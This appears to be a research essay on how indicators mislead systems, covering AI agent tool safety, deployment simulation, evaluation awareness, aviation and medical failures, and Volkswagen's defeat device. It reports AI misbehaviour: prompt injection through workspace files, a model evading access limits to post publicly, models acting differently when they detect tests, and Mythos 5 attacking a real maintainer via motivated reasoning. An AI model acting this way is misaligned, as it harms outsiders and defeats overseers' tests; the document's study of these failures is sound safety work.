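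Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern in 17,420 runs of six commercial and open-weight models from late 2025 and early 2026. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of the runs designed to provoke one, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. This range is narrow partly because any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden in four of the six subject areas. Still, Claude's advantage came mostly from using tools less.

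The system prompt also had a large effect. A reminder to check that each action was authorised raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Even with the reminder, there were 219 runs across the six models in which the model made the forbidden call and then refused the request in its final text. A developer who tested only the final text would have counted these as successes.

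The software that connects a model to its tools may matter too. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as personal assistants on 120 cases, with harmful instructions planted in workspace files, emails or web pages. Over 2,520 runs, the attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1. The rate against Sonnet rose to 45.8% and 48.6% in two other agent frameworks, but with 120 cases, a difference of that size could be chance.

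Despite the paper's subtitle, *"Safe" LLMs, Unsafe Agents*, its main results include no chat-only condition, so they don't measure the effect of adding tools. They are more informative about how attack success varies with the source of a tool's information. On average, attacks through workspace files succeeded 69.4% of the time, compared with 38.4% for attacks through web pages. Two agents that both have a tool for reading text may therefore face quite different risks, which wouldn't be apparent from a list of tool names.

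### Whether safety training carries over

Much of this gap may come from training. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that nearly all the environments it used to teach Claude 4 harmlessness were conversations without tool calls. It later added tool definitions to them. But it was surprised to find that a dataset of only conversations improved behaviour in a test where the model had to use tools on its own while facing an ethical dilemma.

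*SIGMA* (2026) reports an even larger transfer. Training on single-turn conversations about dilemmas cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour in a similar test from 79.1% to 3.8% with one training method and to 9.0% with another. Training on an existing set of curated safety data cut it only to 27.2%. Chat training can therefore improve how agents behave, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the content of the training data.

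Training a model to refuse in text is less dependable. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers trained models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models also became less likely to call a search tool for harmful requests and still behaved normally on harmless ones. Two other models stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, which a developer who tested only harmful requests would have mistaken for success.

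A model trained with tools may still fail to behave safely on new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to transfer to new tasks. The paper attributes this partly to the complicated way safe behaviour depends on the task. Good results with a calendar tool may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave with a payment tool.

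Once a model has learned to behave safely with tools, later training need not undo it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model plays the part of the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, such as raising a patient's dose without being told the new amount. Plaut trained four small open-weight models for safety and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain survived. The measure is

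persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness alone)

For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.5 out of 3 and safety training alone gave 2.5, then 84% persistence would mean a score of 2.34 after both.

This result concerns further training within one kind of environment. It doesn't show that safety learned in conversation transfers to agents, and Plaut's baseline scores suggest that it often doesn't. Before his training, all 19 open-weight models he tested scored between 1.2 and 1.8 for safety, although their developers had already given safety training to at least the four main ones. The GPT-5 models scored between 2.2 and 2.6, so the weakness isn't universal. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make the persistence less impressive.

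### Simulating the tools before release

If chat results aren't conclusive, the developer has to test the model with the tools. Replaying past runs is harder with tools than in chat, because the tools may now respond differently. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by the company's own employees. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 took over partway through, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

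- The original run, so that an identical call could get an identical response, including any error that had occurred.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could execute commands that needed no outside connection.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other runs.
- Read-only access to network services.

The realism test gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

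The 49.5% shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference, not that the responses were right. A simulator could report that a program's tests passed when they would really have failed. The judge would see nothing odd, but the model would never face the failure that might have tempted it to cheat. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often bring out misbehaviour. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself, which gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

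Nearly all of this help disappears when a tool is new. The original runs contain no calls to it, and the database has none of its responses. The old code is useful only if the tool can run inside it. Read-only access can show what a new payment service would return for a balance enquiry, but not what happens after a payment. The old requests are also unlikely to include tasks that need the new tool, since nobody asked the agent to pay an invoice when it couldn't.

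A new combination of familiar tools raises a milder form of the same difficulty. An agent that can read web pages and an agent that can send email may each have a long record, but neither record shows what happens when one agent reads a page and then emails someone about it. A product with 20 optional tools has more than a million possible combinations, so most will never have a record of their own.

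Developers can still test a new tool from its description, as ToolEmu does. Plaut found that the scores barely depended on which capable model simulated the tools, which is reassuring but doesn't show that real tools would respond the same way. Anthropic takes a similar approach to finding unknown failures. Its researchers think of situations where an agent could do harm, write them up as simulated deployments and run models through them using Petri, its open-source auditing tool. Such tests can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, because nobody knows yet how often users will create the situation.

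### Longer tasks

Developers also usually know in advance when task length will change. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step. It causes harm in 0.2% of tasks with 20 steps and 18% of tasks with 2,000. A developer can calculate the rate for long tasks from records of short ones, as long as the chance per step stays the same. If that chance doubles in the second half of the long task, the rate rises to 26%.

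The chance per step may well rise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. During limited internal use, the new model also did things the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, the model was told to post results only to the company's internal chat, but it also posted them publicly after spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up, and a half-hour test would have missed this behaviour. Checking each action separately was not enough either, because some of the other unwanted behaviour consisted of steps that looked acceptable one at a time.

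The model was new as well as long-running, so it's unclear how much the length of its runs contributed to these incidents. OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match the length of real tasks. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

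## When the indicator misleads, and how to limit the damage

Most indicators are sometimes wrong, though a list of connected tools almost never is. A sensor can fail and give a false reading. An accurate reading can also mislead, because what it implied in the training data doesn't hold in a new setting. And an indicator that distinguishes tests from real use can make a system look better in testing than it will be afterwards. The best-documented cases involve aircraft, hospitals and cars, and there are now some involving language models.

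### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX also crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. In both accidents, an automatic system pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's new engines changed its handling at high angles of attack, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle was high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

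Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before, and a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS lowered the nose, the captain raised it again with a switch on the control wheel, and five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

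On the previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and reached their destination. A crew could therefore survive the fault, but only if they could diagnose it amid several false warnings.

On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's stayed near 15, according to Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019). A simple plausibility check would have rejected 74.5 degrees but might have accepted the Lion Air readings. Comparing the two sensors on each aircraft would have exposed both faults.

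Boeing's corrected software compares the sensors. When the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the aircraft to fly again in 2020, it explained that MCAS now switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Losing MCAS makes the handling slightly worse in a rare situation, which is less dangerous than a false activation.

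### Air France 447

In June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its speed readings over the Atlantic. Less than five minutes later it hit the water, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report (2012) that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three probes, but they failed together because they shared a design and flew through the same cloud.

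Unlike the 737 MAX, the A330 detected that its readings disagreed and stopped relying on them. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from their normal mode to a simpler one that needs less information but lacks the normal protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled. The ice cleared within about a minute, but the controls stayed in the simpler mode for the rest of the flight.

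The switch to the simpler mode worked as designed, and the aircraft was still flyable. Holding the usual pitch and engine power would have been enough. But a fallback to human control depends on how well people are prepared for it, and the BEA found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

The stall warning was a second misleading signal, and it made matters worse. It depends on the angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. The A330 was falling so steeply that its probes measured less than that. The warning therefore stopped in the middle of the stall and came back when the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. The 60-knot rule was itself an indicator of whether to trust another sensor, and it failed in conditions its designers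 had not expected.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

An accurate indicator can also mislead. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

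A network trained to identify the source of an image was right more than 99.9% of the time. The source also predicted the diagnosis well, because 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. When Zech and colleagues widened the difference in pneumonia rates in the training data, the networks scored higher on the combined test but not in Indiana.

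Using the hospital as a clue was reasonable within those two places, because pneumonia was more common in X-rays from Mount Sinai than in those from the NIH. But Indiana was a new indicator value, and the training data gave no way to tell whether its rate would be 34% or 1%, which is what it turned out to be. As with the engine recordings, a random split into training and test data would have hidden the problem.

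The networks of 2018 are out of date, but later work found that collecting data from more hospitals doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pairs of chest X-ray collections. In 43% of their settings, adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients. The added data had introduced a difference between hospitals that the network could exploit.

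Removing such clues has limits too. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied networks that could infer patients' demographic characteristics from medical images. Corrections that made a network fair at its original hospital often failed to make it fair elsewhere. Networks whose internal features carried less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals. A developer who expects to use a network only at its original hospital may therefore reasonably keep a clue that should be discarded if the network will be used elsewhere.

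### Cars that recognised the emissions test

In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while following a fixed pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

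The indicator was accurate in this case. The regulator was misled because the test results provided almost no information about performance on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have made the regulator more confident in the same result.

Thompson and colleagues exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving three diesel cars with portable instruments on board (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval procedure.

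The software could also misclassify normal driving as a test. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement, its engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system and caused breakdowns. They then used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more reliably, which made the cars pollute more on the road.

### How easily language models recognise tests

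A language model can learn what tests look like from its training, so nobody has to program it to recognise them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it with GPT-5.2 while developing deployment simulation. They gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use.

The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for tests was this high whether they were public or private, measured ability or misbehaviour, and included tools or not. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

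Simulated deployments looked much more like real use than the traditional alignment tests did. Williams and colleagues used three measures: the classification above, how often the model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test, and how often it discussed oversight or grading more broadly. On all three, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. In the traditional tests, the model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

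A made-up example shows how such recognition could affect a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 98.9% of traditional test runs, the misbehaviour rate measured in those tests will be 0.11%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.38% of the time, the rate will be 9.5%. In a simulated deployment, even if it suspects a test 2.6 times as often as in real use, the measured rate will be 8.6%.

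The measurements don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. The copies were answering a direct question about a finished record, and the model doing the work may never have considered whether it was in a test.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its tendency to consider the question and act on the answer. It measures only the ability, because methods for measuring the tendency are still immature. Most published figures on evaluation awareness also concern the ability, which is necessary for Volkswagen-style behaviour but far from sufficient.

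*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of models' ability to detect tests across 37 open models and found that the measures mostly don't rise and fall together. The models' success at detecting tests came mainly from sensitivity to benchmark format. A model may therefore detect a test by its multiple-choice format without having any representation of being watched.

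*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open-weight models represent internally with what they write. In every model, a simple classifier on internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and the prompts with the strongest internal signal were hardly more likely to produce such a sign. Searching a model's text for statements like "this is a test" could therefore miss most cases in which the model recognizes one.

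Finding out whether recognition changes behaviour requires changing the recognition while keeping the task the same, which researchers can do by strengthening or weakening the internal signals associated with it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing signals related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more often. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them, although suppressing a signal may also have side effects.

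*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that altering models' awareness of being tested significantly changed their safety behaviour, but in different directions for different models. A model might refuse a harmful request because it thinks someone is checking, or comply because it thinks the request is an exercise in which nobody can get hurt. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore doesn't know which way to correct the result.

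Researchers can check their methods against a known answer by deliberately training a model to behave differently in tests and in real use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trains a model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, in tests but not in real use. Altering the model's internal activity then made it write code in tests as it would in use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models that behaved similarly. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, and the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

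Training can also increase reasoning about tests without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined a stretch of o3's training aimed only at improving the model's abilities. The share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of the tests, misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more so, which shows that recognising oversight didn't guarantee good behaviour.

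Schoen and Nitishinskaya are more concerned about a model that behaves well only because it believes someone is monitoring it. Such a model might behave badly if it infers from a customer's privacy settings that nobody keeps records. They also show why improvement is hard to interpret. In a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between the end of that stretch of training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well, or it may have stopped writing that reasoning down.

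### An attack on a target the model called simulated

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which behaved better in tests, a language model behaved worse in July 2026 while describing a real person as part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the challenge. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

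In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas". If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using replays without internet access. They restarted the model just before the attack with a summary of its earlier work, to which they added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

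With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every run. Adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs. A developer who checked the model's understanding by asking it questions would have wrongly expected it not to attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments favored a simulated maintainer, the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Unlike an air thermometer's reading, an indicator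 that a model infers for itself can be biased by what the model is trying to do.

The replays were themselves simulations, so a model that called them simulated would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. In a larger set of 100 simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, compared with fewer than 10% for Mythos 5. This objection is therefore weaker for Mythos 5, but it still applies.

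In those 100 challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

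They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that nothing is real. This will sometimes count harmless role-play against a model. But the alternative is to excuse any model that produces a reason why its targets don't matter, and Mythos 5 produced such a reason about a real person.

More realistic tests reduce the problem at its source, but only partly. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) draws on a distinction between awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment and awareness that comes from the task itself. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues in the environment. But to test whether a model would sabotage its overseers, an evaluator has to give it an opportunity to do so, and that opportunity may reveal the test however realistic the files and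 tools are.

### What a misreading costs

The earlier example with two equally likely regimes shows how inaccurate an indicator can be before a model would do better without it. In that example, "yes" is right 90% of the time in regime A and 20% of the time in regime B. The pooled model has an error of 45%, and the informed model has an error of 15% if its indicator is perfect.

Now suppose that a fraction q of the readings is wrong, equally often in both regimes. After a wrong reading the model answers "no" in A, where it is wrong 90% of the time, or "yes" in B, where it is wrong 80% of the time. Its average error after a wrong reading is therefore 85%, and overall

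error = 0.15(1 − q) + 0.85q = 0.15 + 0.7q

This exceeds the pooled model's 0.45 once q is above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The regimes differ so much here that an indicator can be wrong two times in five and still be worth trusting. If they differed less, the pooled model would lose less by ignoring them, and the limit on q would be lower.

Noise that was present in training does less harm, since the model can learn how reliable the readings are. The table compares a model that treats every reading as correct with one that uses q to choose the best answer for each reading.

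| Share of readings that are wrong | Error of a model that trusts them | Error of a model that knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 29% | 29% |
| 43% | 45% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% |
| 100% | 85% | 15% |

Up to 43%, the two models give the same answers, although the first is overconfident. Above 43%, the model given the share never does worse than the pooled model. It ignores the indicator at 50% and reverses it at 60%, so an indicator that is always wrong is as useful to this model as one that is always right.

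The damage therefore comes from a change in reliability after training. A model trained on perfect readings has an error of 57% when 60% of its later readings are wrong. The Lion Air sensor would have been harmless if it had always read 21 degrees too high and the software had subtracted 21. For the same reason, adding noise to an indicator during training protects a model only if the noise resembles the indicator's later errors.

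The calculation also assumes that mistakes are equally common in both regimes, but sensors often fail in the conditions where they matter most. If q_A and q_B are the shares of wrong readings within each regime, the error is 0.15 + 0.4q_A + 0.3q_B. A sensor stuck on A makes the informed model always answer "yes", which gives an error of 45%, the same as the pooled model's. A sensor stuck on B gives 55%. Overall accuracy would not distinguish the two sensors, because both are wrong half the time.

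### Independent readings

A second sensor can reveal that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. Suppose that two sensors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, and that the system uses the pooled model whenever they disagree. They agree on the right regime 81% of the time, agree on the wrong one 1% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. The overall error is

0.81 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.211

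A single sensor gives 0.22, so in normal operation the second one brings almost no benefit. It helps when a sensor breaks. If the first starts giving the wrong regime every time, a system that relies on it alone has an error of 85%, compared with 49% for a system with both. An operator who judged the second sensor by its effect in normal operation might well decide not to pay for it.

With three sensors, the system can take a majority vote. If each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if half of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as ice, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more identical sensors cannot bring that below 5%.

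A vote can even favour the faulty sensors. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, during a check of its low-speed behaviour, killing all seven people on board. The BEA (2010) found that water had entered two of the three angle-of-attack sensors while workers rinsed the aircraft, then frozen in flight. Both sensors stuck at almost the same value, so the computers accepted their readings and the stall protection did not work.

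Independent readings should come from different kinds of evidence. An aircraft can check its airspeed reading against engine power and pitch. An age-prediction system can compare a stated age with patterns of use, and a model with a date in its prompt can check that date against a recent document. Adding a different kind of source takes more work than duplicating a sensor, and the source is often less accurate, but it can still be the better addition because it has different faults.

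### Falling back to the pooled model

When a reading looks suspicious, the system can ignore the indicator and use the pooled model. This limits the loss if the reading is wrong but gives up the benefit of knowing the regime if it is correct. In the example, ignoring a wrong reading lowers the error by 0.40, from 0.85 to 0.45, while ignoring a correct one raises it by 0.30, from 0.15 to 0.45.

Suppose that 5% of readings are wrong and that a check catches 90% of them. If each wrong reading caught prevents 0.40 errors on average, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.40 errors per case, or 18 per 1,000 cases. If the check also rejects a fraction f of the correct readings, and each of these rejections adds 0.30 errors on average, it adds 0.95 × 0.30 × f errors per case. The check therefore causes more errors than it prevents if it rejects more than about 6% of correct readings.

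The right threshold for distrusting an indicator depends on the stakes, as it did for age prediction. On the 737 MAX, a false activation of MCAS was far worse than a missed one, so the software should stop relying on the sensors as soon as they disagree. On a shopping site, a wrong guess about the customer's country leads to an irrelevant advertisement, so the software can tolerate many more doubtful readings.

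The system also needs a real pooled model to fall back to. An informed model with the indicator deleted may not be good enough, as the failures of Higuchi and colleagues' models on short prompts showed. Developers can train a separate pooled model or hide the indicator during part of the training, but either way they have to test the result without the indicator. They should keep testing it after release, because a rarely used fallback can stop working long before anyone notices.

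The system also needs a rule for switching back to the informed model. If it switches back at the first good reading, a sensor with an intermittent fault will make it alternate between models, which can destabilize a controller. The corrected MCAS, once disabled, stays off until the flight ends. That is safe for a function the aircraft rarely needs, but if an indicator improves every prediction, ignoring it for that long would make many predictions worse.

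### Shifting weight according to recent errors

Checks on the indicator's reading can't detect every failure, because an accurate reading may no longer imply what it used to, as with the hospital in the X-ray study. If the right answers become available after each prediction, the system can instead compare how well the informed and pooled models have been performing.

The exponential-weights algorithm is a standard way to do this. Freund and Schapire analysed a version of it in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997). It works as follows with N models.

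1. Give every model a weight of 1.
2. For each case, pick a model at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and use its answer.
3. When the right answer arrives, multiply the weight of every model that was wrong by exp(−η), including models whose answers the system did not use. Leave the others unchanged.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The number η sets how fast the weights respond. With η = 0.074, a model that has made 20 more errors than its only rival has an 18% chance of being selected. If it has made 50 more errors than the rival, its chance is about 2%.

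Let L be the algorithm's expected number of errors over T cases, and L* the number made by the best single model. Then

L ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The proof tracks the total weight. If the algorithm has probability p of being wrong on a case, that case multiplies the total weight by at most exp(−ηp + η²/8), by Hoeffding's lemma. After T cases, the total is therefore at most N·exp(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the best model's own weight, exp(−ηL*). Combining these two inequalities and rearranging gives the bound.

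The second term on the right shrinks as η grows, and the third increases. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

L ≤ L* + √(T ln N / 2)

For two models and 1,000 labelled cases, η is 0.074 and the extra term is 18.6 errors. The table shows the expected errors in the two-regime example.

| Indicator over 1,000 cases | Informed model | Pooled model | Exponential weights, at most |
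|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 150 | 450 | 169 |
| Wrong 60% of the time | 570 | 450 | 469 |

Trusting the bad indicator leads to 120 more errors than using the pooled model, and the algorithm limits this excess to 19. When the indicator works, the algorithm makes at most 19 more errors than trusting it would, whereas always using the pooled model makes 300 more. These limits hold however the data change, even if they follow no pattern. In this example, the algorithm would actually make about ten more errors than the pooled model when the indicator is bad.

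The guarantee compares the algorithm with the best single model over the whole period, which is less helpful if the indicator fails partway through. Suppose the indicator is perfect for 500 cases and then wrong 60% of the time. By the 500th case, the pooled model has made about 150 more errors than the model that uses the indicator. It then catches up by only 0.12 errors per case, so the algorithm would mostly use the broken indicator for another 1,250 cases, until the two models' weights became equal.

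*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) gives a method that keeps any model's weight from falling too low to recover quickly. After every case, each model passes a small fraction of its weight to the others. The drawback is that the system keeps using the worse model some of the time, even when nothing has changed.

An even simpler method is to use whichever model made fewer errors recently, but it is hard to choose how many recent cases to compare. With fewer cases, the method reacts sooner but is more likely to pick the worse model by chance. If the readings are wrong 60% of the time, the informed model would still look better than the pooled one in about 5% of samples of 100 cases, and at least as good in about a quarter of samples of 20.

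All of these methods need outcomes, and they adapt more slowly when outcomes arrive late. If each outcome arrives 500 cases late, the algorithm chooses between the two models at random for the first 500 cases. With the bad indicator, this adds 30 errors. For a lender whose loans take months to fail, the indicator could break and recover before the algorithm adjusted its weights. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't score both models on every case without lending to some people it would otherwise reject.

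Weighting by recent errors works best for many small decisions whose outcomes are soon known, such as recommending songs or predicting demand. It offers little protection when a single misreading can be fatal. The limits on MCAS's authority guard against that danger by letting pilots overcome a false activation, even when both sensors give the same wrong angle.
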